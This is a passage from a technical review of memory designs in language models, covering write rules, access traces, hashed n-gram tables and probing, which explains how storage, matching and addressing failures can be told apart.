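There is less support for the part about prefixes. Only about a fifth of the misses show the clearest sign of a prefix error, which is a slot with the right last token and the wrong text before it. A broader definition could also include some of the needles from other texts. The query also reflects earlier tokens, so the third digit of one needle might match the third digit of another even though the digits differ. Unrelated tokens and empty slots are hard to fit into either definition.

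A more basic problem is that all of these errors are in single slots during a correct answer. The claim would be more interesting if it held for wrong answers, but testing that requires traces of them. The test set has 500 questions for each text length, so an accuracy of 70 percent leaves 150 failures to trace. In these failures, the needed digit might be missing from all 16 slots, and a write record would then show whether it was stored intact somewhere else.

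In the February revision, Zhao and Jones removed the paragraph but kept the trace. They argue that the model can combine many slots despite errors in some of them, which is a separate claim about robustness. A later version appeared in July 2026 at *Continual Adaptation at Scale*, a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In its abstract, they mention difficulty retaining what the memory has learned, but they don't discuss matching errors there or on their poster. They may simply have lacked space, since ICML limited the main text of workshop papers to four pages. They have not explained why they dropped the claim in February, so it is best treated as an open hypothesis rather than one they have refuted.

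### How much one write stores

The write rule itself gives a reason to take storage seriously. Consider a token that is the only writer to its eight slots, so that N_i = 1, and suppose that its weights stay the same afterwards. After the write, the same query returns

v̂_new = sum of s_i (V_i + g s_i (v − v̂))

The first part of each term adds up to the old v̂. The second adds g (v − v̂) times the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting from the target gives

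v − v̂_new = (1 − g · sum of s_i²) (v − v̂)

The factor in front is the share of the error that remains. With eight equal weights of 1/8, the squares add up to 8/64, or 0.125. Even with the gate fully open, one write removes only an eighth of the error and leaves 0.875 of it. Each further pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.875.

| Weights | Gate | Left after 1 pass | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
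| Eight equal weights | 1 | 0.875 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Eight equal weights | 0.2 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.07 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| All weight on one slot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the remainder does harm depends on what the slots held before. If their values were all zero, a single pass with eight equal weights would return one eighth of the target. This vector is short but points in exactly the right direction, and the layer rescales its output to a standard length before passing it on, so the result would be perfect if the gate were fully open. If the gate were partly closed, the current token's own value could outweigh the short vector.

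If the slots held older material of the same length as the target, the same write would leave seven parts old content to one part new. After four passes, the ratio of old to new would be 0.59 to 0.41. The new content would exceed the old only on the sixth pass. But the log would label all eight slots with the new token from the first pass onwards.

Individual slots can keep even more of their old content than this, because the rule corrects the average and not each slot. Suppose two slots with equal weights contain c and −c, so their average is zero. One write adds half of the target v to each, leaving c + ½v and −c + ½v. A read of both returns ½v because the old content cancels, but each slot still contains all of its old content. A later query that selects only one of the two slots returns the old content along with the new.

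The calculation also changes when tokens write to the same slots. Suppose two tokens use the same eight slots with equal weights and open gates, and their targets are a and b. Averaging their changes moves the memory an eighth of the way towards the midpoint of a and b. More passes bring it closer to that midpoint, never to a or b alone, so repetition can repair a weak write but can't separate two items with the same address.

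These figures describe an idealised token. In the real model, many tokens write at once, and the weights change as the sub-keys move. The calculation still shows that a token can be written to this memory without being stored well enough to read back, and that a log of latest writes records only that it was written.

### Why rereading helps

The needle tests are consistent with this. Zhao and Jones found that models without full attention scored below 10 percent in many cases after one reading. A second reading raised accuracy above 50 percent, and further readings raised it above 70. Their workshop poster gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. The method also worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, although the models had trained on sequences of only about 4,000.

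A gradual change in what the memory holds may explain the large jump from one reading to two, because an answer probably counts only if all six digits are right. If the digits were independent, raising the accuracy per digit from 65 to 90 percent would raise the share of correct answers from about 8 to 53 percent, and 95 percent accuracy per digit would give 74 percent.

The question was the same after one reading as after four, so the change must come from rereading's effect on the memory. The simplest explanation is that a single write is too weak and repetition strengthens it. If so, most of the wrong answers after one reading would be storage failures. That is hard to reconcile with the January claim if the claim was meant to cover wrong answers too.

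There is also a matching explanation. Layer 10 computes its queries from a state that already includes what layer 2 returned. On the first reading, layer 2 has nothing from this text to return when layer 10 writes the needle, but it does by the time the question comes. On the second reading, layer 2 returns content from the text while layer 10 is writing, so the address layer 10 writes to should be more like the one it reads from when answering the question. This resembles Thomson and Tulving's finding that a cue works best when it was present during study. Each pass also adjusts the sub-keys, which adds a further complication.

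An experimenter could test whether the problem is weak writing or matching by replacing four weak writes with one strong one. For a lone writer with fixed weights, dividing the change by the sum of the squared weights removes the whole error at once. With eight equal weights, the step is eight times as large. If one reading with larger steps did as well as four ordinary readings, weak writing would be the main problem. If it didn't, matching could be the cause, though larger steps would also do more damage to other items in the same slots.

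The gains from rereading show that the memory matters for many of the answers. Sliding-window attention covers the same last 512 tokens however often the model has read the text, and in a text of 4,096 tokens only about one needle in eight would lie within them. Zhao and Jones also froze the memory's values and sub-keys and tested the models on ordinary text. The models' predictions became clearly worse on long documents, but suffered less on short educational web pages. Neither result shows whether the particular slots in the 8320 trace mattered, since Zhao and Jones did not remove any of them to see whether the answer would change.

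### What the gate does to a trace

If the gate is nearly closed, a slot can have a high weight in the trace and still have almost no effect. A slot with a weight of 0.5 behind a gate of 0.1 supplies 5 percent of what the layer passes on before rescaling. The gate value therefore belongs in the log with the addresses and weights.

To see what the gates respond to, Zhao and Jones gave the model the Wikipedia article about Sakana AI, which it had not seen in training, and let the memory update every 32 tokens. The gate at layer 2 stayed high for nearly every token. The gate at layer 10 was more selective and rose sharply at names such as "David Ha", "Llion Jones" and "Ren Ito". Zhao and Jones conclude that the model can distinguish new, specific entities from general language patterns, and uses the rewritable memory for those entities.

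That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on one article and a second text for which the paper gives only the gate values. Names are also rare and hard to predict, so the gate might be responding to those properties rather than to novelty. And since one number controls both reading and writing, a peak doesn't show which of the two is useful at that point. At the first mention of a name, the memory holds nothing about it from this article, so an open gate is more useful for writing than for reading. At later mentions, it could be useful for either.

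The gate during writing may be even more useful for diagnosing errors than the gate during the answer. If the gate was 0.2 when the model read the needle, then with eight equal weights, four readings would leave 90 percent of the error in place, yet the log of latest writes would look the same as if the gate had been open. Zhao and Jones also tested a version in which the gate no longer scaled the write, and its accuracy in the needle tests dropped, so selective writing seems to help.

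Some models hardly use the memory. When Zhao and Jones added it to models whose attention can reach the whole text, the gates settled close to zero. They got these models to use it more by restricting attention to 512 tokens for most of training. A trace from a model with gates near zero could show many hits even though ordinary attention supplied the answer.

### New domains replace old ones

Loss becomes much more likely over longer stretches of text. Zhao and Jones had models read 4 million tokens from each of six domains in turn: mathematics problems, court opinions, philosophy papers, medical papers, chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, and patent backgrounds. Only the fast weights could change. After each domain, they measured how well the models predicted separate texts from all six.

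A model's predictions improved for the domain it had just read, but the improvement often faded as it read others. Zhao and Jones conclude that newer domains replace what the memory had stored. They say more bluntly on their poster that the models "fail to retain memory".

The amount of writing makes this plausible. If accesses were spread evenly, each would reach the slots of one layer this often:

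| Text | Accesses per slot |
|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.125 |
| 128,000-token needle test | about 4 |
| 4 million tokens from one domain | about 122 |

Writes are actually spread unevenly, so popular slots get many more than this and others get fewer. Still, the figures show how old needles can survive a 4,000-token text while knowledge of a whole domain disappears after the next few million tokens. Lessons from the 8320 trace may therefore not apply to longer texts, where overwriting has far more opportunity to cause errors.

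Even here, worse predictions don't prove that the content is gone. The evaluation texts and the weights outside the memory don't change, so each text should produce the same queries at layer 2 every time. But each update changes both the values and the sub-keys. Old values might survive in slots that the old queries no longer reach, which would make part of the loss a matching problem. To check, one could save the memory after the first domain and restore parts of it after the last. If restoring the old sub-keys while keeping the new values recovered the predictions, the content was still stored in slots the queries had stopped reaching. If only restoring the old values helped, later updates had overwritten the content.

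## Access records in other kinds of memory

In the 8320 trace, only a log of writes could link a slot number to a token. Other kinds of memory need different records. In some, the address alone identifies a token in the text. In others, the contents come from training, so a log of the text would not help.

### Head plots and retrieved tokens

Plots of memory access are older than the Transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network to a grid of numbers whose rows serve as slots. The network accesses the grid through read and write heads, each of which assigns the rows weights that sum to 1. A read returns the weighted sum of the rows. To write to a row with weight w, a head first multiplies each number in the row by 1 − we, where e sets how much to erase, and then adds w times the new content.

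Plotting these weights over time gives both an access trace and a write record. When the network copies a sequence, the write head moves along the rows as the sequence comes in, and the read head later follows the same path. The Differentiable Neural Computer, a 2016 successor, also records the order in which it wrote to its rows, so it can read them back in that order.

A head can search by content, but it can also keep its previous weights and shift them to the next row, so a wrong read can come from a wrong step even if no query matched the wrong entry. Shifts can also blur the weights. If all the weight starts on one row, and a head puts 0.8 of each shift on the intended step and 0.1 on each neighbouring one, the intended row has 0.8 of the weight after one step and 0.66 after two, unless the network sharpens the weights again. Explaining a wrong read therefore requires a log of the shifts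 as well as the final weights.

*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) used a cache with one entry per token, which makes tracing easy. One layer of the Transformer could search up to 262,000 past tokens and retrieve the 32 that best matched its query.

To see what the model looked up, Wu and colleagues picked the tokens whose predictions improved most with a larger memory. These were mostly rare words, such as names, citations and function names, that had first appeared too far back for ordinary attention to reach. The clearest cases came from formal proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematics. When the model predicted the name "markov_inequality", it retrieved part of that lemma from 21,633 tokens earlier. The researchers checked ten predictions of lemma names by hand, and in eight of them the model had found the body of the right lemma.

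Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate (a 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 97 percent). Starting from the tokens that gained most also favours successful lookups, so the study gives little evidence about what the model retrieves when it gets something wrong. The search was approximate and found about 90 percent of the true best matches, so an entry could be missing from the list even though its key matched the query well.

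### Crowding in a large memory

Wu and colleagues ran the same model on a 22,000-token mathematics paper with memories of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The larger memory improved predictions on average, with most of the gain coming from a small share of the tokens, but it made predictions of some tokens worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that, for those tokens, a relevant entry may have dropped out of the top 32 because the larger memory held more entries.

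They don't report checking this, but comparing the two lists of retrieved entries would show it. If the relevant entry is in the small memory's list but not the large memory's, crowding has caused a matching error, since the large memory still holds that entry. The small memory is more prone to storage failures because it drops its oldest entries to make room. A token that gained from more memory may therefore have needed an entry that the small memory had dropped. Enlarging a cache reduces storage failures but makes matching errors more likely.

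Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Transformer*, measured the crowding directly. They let a model attend to the previous part of the document it was reading, mixed with passages from unrelated documents, and calculated how much of the attention went to the right document. With d passages in total, the share was about 1/d (1.6 percent for 64 passages), as expected if the model couldn't tell them apart. They call this the distraction issue and attribute it to ordinary training, which does not encourage the model to separate the keys of different documents.

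An average of 1/d supports the earlier point that real distractors compete more strongly than random keys. It doesn't mean that every lookup fails, because the model may still find the one entry it needs at the few tokens where that matters.

Including passages from unrelated documents during training taught the model to tell them apart, which removed most of the distraction. In a test on books, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.18 as the memory grew to more than 500,000 tokens from many books. A model with three billion parameters, trained in a similar way, found a hidden passkey 94.5 percent of the time in texts of 100,000 tokens and 73 percent of the time in texts of 256,000. The passkey's entries were still in the cache in the longer texts, so most of the extra errors were probably matching errors or use failures.

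### Cached tokens as citations

If every retrieved entry points to a token, a model could show its sources as it writes. *Extended Mind Transformers* (Klett and Ahle, 2024) adds this ability to existing models without retraining them. The model processes a document and caches its keys and values. Then, for each token the model generates, most or all of its layers pick the cached tokens that best match their queries. The software returns the positions of these tokens along with the answer. In one example, the software highlights the tokens that the model retrieved most often while generating "1971".

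Klett and Ahle call these "causal citations". They contrast these with systems that search for documents and paste them into the prompt, where nothing shows which part the model used. Per-token retrieval narrows this down, but "causal" is too strong. The software counts how often the layers retrieved each token but, like the hit count in the 8320 trace, leaves out the weights. Llama-2-7b has 32 layers, so retrieving 12 tokens in each makes 384 selections per generated token, or more if the attention heads choose separately. As in any cache, the information stored at the highlighted token may also have come from earlier words.

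The main test of the Extended Mind models scored their answers, not their citations. It used Wikipedia articles of up to 16,000 tokens, with facts replaced by plausible false ones. For example, one article named Terry Allen, instead of Lee Hazlewood, as the writer of the song "These Boots Were Made For Walking". A model that answers "Terry Allen" can't be relying on what it learned in training. The smaller Extended Mind model had only the question in its prompt and reached the article through the cache. It gave the altered answer in 34 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the article's length. Those answers almost certainly came from the memory, but the scores don't show whether they came from the passages the software would have highlighted. Removing those passages would be a better test of that.

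Two of their other results are more useful for telling the failures apart. In the first, they asked a model when the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck became a French citizen, and varied k, the number of cached tokens it could retrieve. When k was five, it answered the early 1960s; when k was six, the early 1970s; and when k was seven, 1971. The cache was the same each time, so the information was stored but the lower cut-offs had excluded it. This is only one example, but anyone who can change k can run the same check on a wrong answer.

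In the second, they allowed only the last half of the layers to retrieve. The number of correct answers on 4,000-token articles fell from 85 of 224 to 7, although the articles had not changed and the upper layers could still search their caches. A list of the tokens those layers retrieved could have included the right passage and still been little help in explaining why the answer was wrong.

### Addresses computed from the words

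The designs described so far choose entries by comparing a query with keys or by moving along from the last position. Engram, the fixed-knowledge module in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, instead calculates the address from the text. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same. Hash functions turn each of these sequences, or n-grams, into row numbers. A hash function always gives the same number for the same input, but the numbers don't reflect meaning, so "Leeds train" and "train to Leeds" lead to unrelated rows.

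With eight hash functions for each length, every token reads 16 rows, which the module joins into one long vector. A gate compares this vector with the model's current state and reduces the vector's effect if the two don't fit. The context therefore affects how much of the rows' content gets through, but not which rows the model reads. A matching error in the usual sense can't happen at the lookup, though the gate can still block useful content or admit the wrong meaning of an ambiguous phrase.

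Different n-grams can share a row. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter version of Engram in which each hash function has its own table of about 16 million rows. The original paper's vocabulary has roughly 99,000 distinct tokens after merging variants, which allows almost 10 billion two-token sequences, or about 600 for each row, although most never occur in real text. The module looks up each sequence in eight tables, and two sequences that collide in one almost never collide in the other seven, so a collision affects only about an eighth of what the module retrieves for that sequence length.

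Engram's developers also plotted gates that opened at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". The model computes eight gate values for each token, and the plots show only the ones that best fit this pattern. The plots are good evidence that some gates respond to familiar phrases, but not that all do.

The list of rows may also be incomplete. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek's recent model adds the gated content directly, while Alibaba's Qwen model first mixes it with content from three earlier positions, spaced three tokens apart. In the Qwen version, 64 row lookups contribute directly to the result at each token. A trace of only the current token's 16 rows leaves out the other 48.

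### Written at one address, sought at another

*Delta N-gram* (Hao Wu, 2026; not the Wu of *Memorizing Transformers*) turns a table of this kind into a memory that the model can write to while in use. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reads 16 rows of 160 numbers at every token. The method leaves the trained table unchanged and stores all changes in a separate patch, which the model adds to the rows when it reads them.

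A small network, the writer, processes a text in blocks of up to 512 tokens. For each token and each of its 16 rows, it proposes new content and a gate between 0 and 1. If several tokens in a block share a row, the method averages their proposals. A row's patch Δ then changes as follows:

Δ ← (1 − w) Δ + A

Here w is the average gate, and A is the average of the proposals after each is multiplied by its gate. With w = 0.25, the row keeps three quarters of its old patch.

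The addresses depend only on the tokens, so anyone with the text and the hash functions can work out which words wrote to which rows, without running the model. Hao Wu used this kind of audit to investigate two poor results.

The first came from grammar exercises. The writer stored 35,000 examples of how words change form in seven languages, and the model then saw 448 of the same prompts. It answered 103 correctly, and it answered 112 correctly with a version of the writer that reads the existing memory as it writes.

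The second was a complete failure. LoCoMo is a benchmark of ten long conversations with 1,986 questions about them. With a conversation in memory and only the question in the prompt, the model answered every question with "No information available". It gave the same reply when the memory was empty or held a different conversation. It scored 0.44 out of 100 on the 1,540 questions that counted towards the main score, compared with 56.79 when the prompt contained the whole conversation.

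In both tests, the answer begins right after the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the last few tokens before the answer are always the same. Since the hash functions take at most three tokens as input, the model reads the same 16 rows at that point for all 448 exercise prompts and all 1,986 LoCoMo questions.

Those rows had very different write histories in the two tests. The stored exercises used the same template, so answers to thousands of different exercises went into the same 16 rows. This looks like a storage failure caused by overwriting. If every write had w = 0.1, an answer would make up 10 percent of the patch at first and about three millionths of it after a hundred more writes. The real gates vary, but no fixed set of 16 rows could keep that many answers distinct.

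The LoCoMo conversations, by contrast, contained no chat template. Writing them to memory took 3.4 million row accesses, and none touched the 16 rows, so at the first token of the answer the model read only what those rows held from training.

The rows that the model read contained nothing from the conversation, but other rows did, so the empty rows don't establish a storage failure. The model gave the correct answers a slightly higher probability with the right conversation in memory than with the wrong one, so the memory held something specific to each conversation. That doesn't prove that it held the answers, and the right conversation gave no clear advantage over an empty memory.

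"Matching error" doesn't fit well either. It implies that the query selected the wrong entries and that a better query could have selected the right ones. Here hash functions select the rows, without a query. They returned the correct addresses, and rewording the question would not have changed the template after it.

The Leeds train example shows how this can happen. Suppose a conversation contains the words "leaves from platform 7". A writer that has learned to store what comes next would put information about "7" in the rows for "from platform". If a later text repeats "from platform", the model reads those rows and retrieves that information. But if someone asks a question and the answer starts immediately after the template, the model reads the template's rows instead. The information may be intact, but at an address the model doesn't read when it starts the answer. "Addressing mismatch"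 would be a better name for this failure, which needs a different remedy from the other two.

One remedy is to store the information under words that the question is likely to contain. A question about the Leeds train will probably contain "Leeds train", so the writer could put the platform number in the rows for those words. Attention could then carry it forward to the answer. This writer's training did little to encourage this, because it only rewarded predicting how a text continues.

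An earlier prototype suggests that training matters a great deal. After practice on questions and answers, it recalled all 16 new facts, compared with 2 when its memory was empty. But when the questions were reworded with the names unchanged, it recalled only 2. Only about 6 percent of positions in the reworded questions read rows that the facts had written to. This is an extreme form of the encoding specificity that Tulving and Thomson described, because a hash function takes no account of the similar meaning that often helps a person cope with a different wording.

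The prototype also loses stored facts. It answered 46 of 64 questions when asked right after each fact was stored, but only 19 after a chain of 16 writes. Later writes must have caused most of that drop, because the questions were the same. The 18 questions it missed from the start must have another cause.

The memory works better when a later text repeats the wording of an earlier one. In a test with 64 news events, storing an early report improved predictions of a later report on the same event by 0.068 nats per token compared with an empty memory, and by 0.024 compared with storing an unrelated report (a nat is a unit of prediction error). So the writer stored something useful about each event, and the model could use it to continue a related text. Hao Wu considers the mismatch a plausible explanation for the LoCoMo result, but has not tested it by training a writer to make facts available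 at other positions.

The audit also found that unrelated texts share memory rows. All 128 mathematics problems in another test ended with "Solution", a colon and a line break. Eight of the 16 rows read at that point belong to the colon and the line break, which also occur in every grammar exercise. These rows had received 35,000 writes, and their patches had grown to between 4 and 12 times the size of the original rows. A trace would correctly link the model's state on a mathematics problem to exercises in Navajo and Albanian, because the problem and the exercises use the same punctuation.

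### Feed-forward layers as a table of tokens

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has added context. Researchers often describe these layers as a memory for facts from training, but their input mixes the token with everything before it, so there is no fixed list of queries to look up.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple made such a list possible in *MemoryLLM* (2026) by training models whose feed-forward layers receive only the token's starting vector, without any context. These layers always produce the same output for a given token, so one can compute the outputs for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary in advance and store them in a table. The text itself is therefore the access trace. "Leeds" retrieves the same vectors in a sentence about trains as in one about football, and attention has to supply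 the difference between the two contexts.

The lookup is exact only at the level of tokens. Inside each layer, the output is a weighted sum of many values, with no top-k cut-off. When the researchers grouped tokens by these weights in the first layer, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. "Leeds" and "York" would therefore probably draw on many of the same values, so an edit meant for one could change the other.

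Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the contribution of these layers and concluded that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. Halving the contribution cut accuracy by 70 percent on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task, but by only 1 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. However, the full model scored only 62 percent on BoolQ, about what it would get by always answering yes, so it had little accuracy to lose. The 11 percent drop on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, is better evidence for their claim.

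The simpler design predicts text less accurately. On web text, a model with this design and 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 22.1, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size (lower is better). A hybrid that keeps some context in its feed-forward layers removes much of the difference, but only part of each layer has a readable table.

### How far back an address leads

An entry's provenance is the text that its content came from. The designs differ in how much of it an address reveals.

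| Memory | What the address leads back to | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of past tokens | Exactly one token in the text | How much of the entry comes from earlier words |
| Neural Turing Machine | All the writes that gave the row some weight | Each write's share, unless a log keeps the weights and erasures |
| Rewritable product-key slots | The last writer, if the log keeps only the latest write | Earlier writers and what remains of their content |
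| Delta N-gram | Every place in the stored texts with an n-gram that hashes to the row | Which of those places supplied the useful part |
| Engram | The n-grams that share the row | Which training texts shaped it |
| Apple's MemoryLLM | One token in the vocabulary | Which training texts shaped its output |

For memories that blend new content with old, a complete log can give each write's share of the current content, not just the name of the last writer. In Delta N-gram, each write leaves a fraction 1 − w of the old patch in place. A write's present share is therefore its own w multiplied by the 1 − w of every later write to that row. If w is always 0.25, a label naming only the last writer would account for 25 percent of the patch. The write before that supplies about 19 percent, and the last ten writes together supply 94 percent.

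The same method works for the Neural Turing Machine, where the fraction lost is w multiplied by the erase value. It is harder to apply to the memory of Zhao and Jones, because the change to each slot depends on what all eight slots return, so one would have to trace them together. The method understates old content in the version of Delta N-gram that reads its memory while writing, because earlier texts can influence what the writer proposes for later ones.

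Tracing stored content to its source in Engram or MemoryLLM would require a log of training itself. This log would be enormous, and for common phrases it would not narrow the source down much. Training can change the rows for "of the" every time a text contains those two words, so the log for those rows would include nearly every English document in the training data.

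## Decoding the memory to see whether the missing fact is there

A probe can sometimes show whether the Leeds platform was still in memory when the question was asked, which a log of writes can't. If a probe trained on saved copies of the memory predicts the platform correctly much more often than chance, the platform was still there. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because it may have been applied in the wrong place or been too simple for the way the model stores information.

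### What a good score has to beat

Ridge regression is one of the simplest probes. For a list of numbers x from the memory, it predicts Wx, with the matrix W that minimises

sum of ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

over the training examples, where y stands for the right answer. The second term penalises large weights, so the probe relies on patterns that many examples share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then score the probe on texts it has not seen. The answers must also vary between texts. If Leeds trains always left from platform 7, the probe could learn to say "7" without any help from the memory.

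Even on unseen texts, a probe can score well for the wrong reasons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. They wanted probes to be selective, with high accuracy on the real labels and low accuracy on the random ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's colour from vectors inside several models. For one version of Llama, the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 percent of the time, but the control scored 88 percent. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses could cover nearly all of them. Without the control, six such results would have counted as successes.

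If the memory has keys, a more direct control is to run the same probe on the same memory with a different item's key. If the probe still outputs the Leeds platform, that answer isn't coming from the Leeds entry.

An untrained network is another useful baseline, because probes can decode a good deal even from random features (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to rebuild a 512-token text from a single vector inside a language model. With one architecture, the decoder got 5.5 percent of the tokens right when the language model was trained and 4.7 percent when it was untrained.

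Badger also tried the method on models trained to reproduce their input. These models reproduced 91.8 percent of the tokens when they used the decoders trained with them. When Badger froze such a model and trained a new decoder for it, the new decoder recovered only 77.0 percent. A probe can therefore miss content that is certainly there, so a low score is weak evidence that the content is missing unless the same probe has succeeded on a memory that works.

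### A failed model with half the answers in memory

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, applied most of these checks to models that had failed a recall task. Each sequence has 512 tokens, 80 percent of them noise and the rest pairs of keys and values. When a key appears again, the model has to produce its value. Each model has about 78,000 parameters and a single block of mLSTM, a matrix memory with gates that control how strongly each item enters and how quickly older items fade.

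Training on this task is close to all or nothing. A run stays near 3 percent accuracy for hundreds or thousands of steps, until it either climbs sharply to 90 percent or more or runs out of training time. Boesch and Wee call the same pattern in their small recurrent models a "lock-in lottery". Under the original training schedule, 3 of 16 runs succeeded with the ordinary mLSTM, compared with 9 of 16 with an orthogonalised read. This read evens out the strengths of the matrix's directions before applying the query, so that a few directions dominated by noise can't obscure the rest.

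Aquino-Michaels took the key k_u that the model had used to write a pair and multiplied it by the memory matrix C_t at the time of the question. Ridge regression then predicted the value token from the result, k_uᵀC_t. The control used the stored key of another pair from the same sequence.

| Models | Answered correctly | Decoded with the right key | Decoded with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
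| 7 failed, orthogonalised read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, orthogonalised read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed models held about half of the values they were asked for but could produce hardly any of them. The wrong-key scores confirm that the result depends on the address, and the successful models confirm that the probe works on this kind of memory.

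Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models had not learned to read a partly intact memory. The training experiments fit this explanation. Writing with the delta rule kept far more directions of the matrix in use, yet only 2 of 16 runs succeeded. Lowering the learning rate more slowly raised the ordinary model's successes from 3 to 11 in the same number of steps, so the architecture already had enough capacity. Aquino-Michaels also trained 16 models with the orthogonalised read and then gradually switched them back to the ordinary one. Twelve finished above 95 percent, which is why the paper calls the orthogonalised read a removable scaffold. Adding it to 12 models that had finished training at chance level did not make any of them succeed.

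Reading from memory has two steps, however, and the probe replaces both. It supplies a key in place of the model's query, and it translates the returned vector into a token in place of the model's later layers. The wrong answers could therefore come from matching errors, failures to use the returned vector, or both. Aquino-Michaels tried to separate these causes by replacing the query with the stored key and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. But this lowered the accuracy of successful models from 93–97 percent to 19–40 percent, so a low score in a failed model would not show which cause was responsible. The successful models had evidently learned queries that differ from the stored keys and work better with the rest of the network.

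A filter mixes neighbouring tokens before each write, so the model stores the key-value pair when it reaches the value token, not the key token. The decoding therefore worked only with the key vector from the value token's position. Someone who used the vector from the key token's position could easily have concluded that the memory was empty.

### Why half the content is still missing

The same probe scored 52 percent on the failed models' memories, against 88 and 98 percent on the successful ones. So in addition to their reading problem, the failed models stored less information, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't use. Correcting for lucky guesses at the wrong-key rate gives a readable share of (52.3 − 5.2) / (100 − 5.2), or about 50 percent, for the failed models.

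Crosstalk from the noise is one likely cause. Four fifths of the writes are noise, and within 200 training steps the matrix's effective rank (roughly the number of directions it uses) falls from about 11 to about 2.5. Another likely cause is that early pairs fade. The 52.3 percent is an average over all pairs, so recent pairs could be almost intact and early ones gone. Scoring the pairs by age would test this.

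Reading and storage both depend on the keys. If a model has not learned to give different items distinct keys, it will have trouble finding them and will also write them over one another. Aquino-Michaels notes that storage and reading improve together when a run succeeds.

Part of the missing half may be stored in memory even though the probe didn't recover it. The successful models with the ordinary read answered 93.3 percent correctly, but the probe recovered 88.4 percent, so it missed some values that the models could read.

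Aquino-Michaels studied one tiny model on one artificial task. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found a similar gap in language models with about 340 million parameters, using cues instead of probes. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in documents, so a model could not know the new ones from training. KDA, a model with a matrix memory, gave the new answer to 14.4 percent of the original questions. When the prompt instead supplied the four words just before the answer, KDA gave the new answer 60.3 percent of the time. Its memory had therefore held many answers that the questions failed to retrieve. A comparable model with full attention went from 16.4 to 73.8 percent.

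Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained a single DeltaNet layer directly on recall, with a memory the same size as that of one layer in their language models. It returned 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary text gives a model much less practice at recall, since only about 1.7 percent of the tokens in their sample complete a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text. During the last fifth of training, repeating sentences and giving more weight to predictions that need a long context improved recall without enlarging the memory.

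The failure to read is not universal among recurrent models, since Yarden and colleagues trace Mamba's errors mainly to storage.

### A working memory that probes could not read

In *Constant-Memory Recall* (Larson, 2026), the probes failed even though the memory worked. Larson trained a small DeltaNet model on sequences of 32 pairings among 32 words, with each word leading to the next in a random cycle. The model has two blocks, each with a 64-by-64 memory matrix. It picked the right word out of the 32 in 99.95 percent of cases, compared with 3.1 percent for guessing. Accuracy barely changed when filler extended the text before the question to 1,798 tokens.

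Larson then fitted ridge probes on 24,576 examples to recover the vector of the right word from what the matrices return. The score was the cosine between the predicted and true vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average scores were between 0.12 and 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for probes fitted on shuffled data, and no prediction scored above 0.9. Probes on the model's final internal state, just before it produces the answer, averaged 0.89. This model succeeded at the task, but if it had failed, the same low scores would have suggested that its memory was almost empty.

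The 0.9 threshold may have been impossible to reach. Each matrix returns 64 numbers, so a linear probe's outputs all lie in a 64-dimensional space. If the word vectors have 256 numbers, like the model's other internal vectors, and are spread evenly in all directions, about a quarter of their squared length lies in such a space. The average cosine then can't be much above 0.5. This would explain why no prediction reached 0.9, but not why the averages were so low. A fairer test would have scored the probe on choosing among the 32 words, as Larson scored the model. Larson concludes only that these probes failed, not that every linear probe would fail or that the memory stores its content nonlinearly.

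Larson got a much clearer result by setting one matrix at a time to zero after the model had read the pairings and before it received the question.

| Matrix set to zero | Accuracy in three training runs |
|---|---|
| First block | 3.4%, 0.1%, 0.02% |
| Second block | 99.95%, 99.5%, 99.9% |

The model needed the first matrix but barely needed the second. Yet a probe on the first matrix beat its shuffled control by only 0.006, while probes on the second beat theirs by about 0.06. If the separately trained copy Larson used for the probes works the same way as the main models, ranking the matrices by probe score would have put the less important one first.

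Two of the runs scored far below chance without the first matrix. The model may have repeated the word it was asked about, which is always wrong because no word in the cycle leads to itself.

### Rebuilding text from compressed tokens

Some systems compress a long text into a few vectors, which the language model reads in place of the original tokens. Researchers can train a decoder to rebuild the text from these vectors. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for gist tokens, each of which stands for several ordinary tokens in the cache. They trained two decoders, one with a single Transformer layer and one that started as a complete language model with eight billion parameters.

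| Ordinary tokens per gist token | Rebuilt by the one-layer decoder | Rebuilt by the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.9% | 77.3% |
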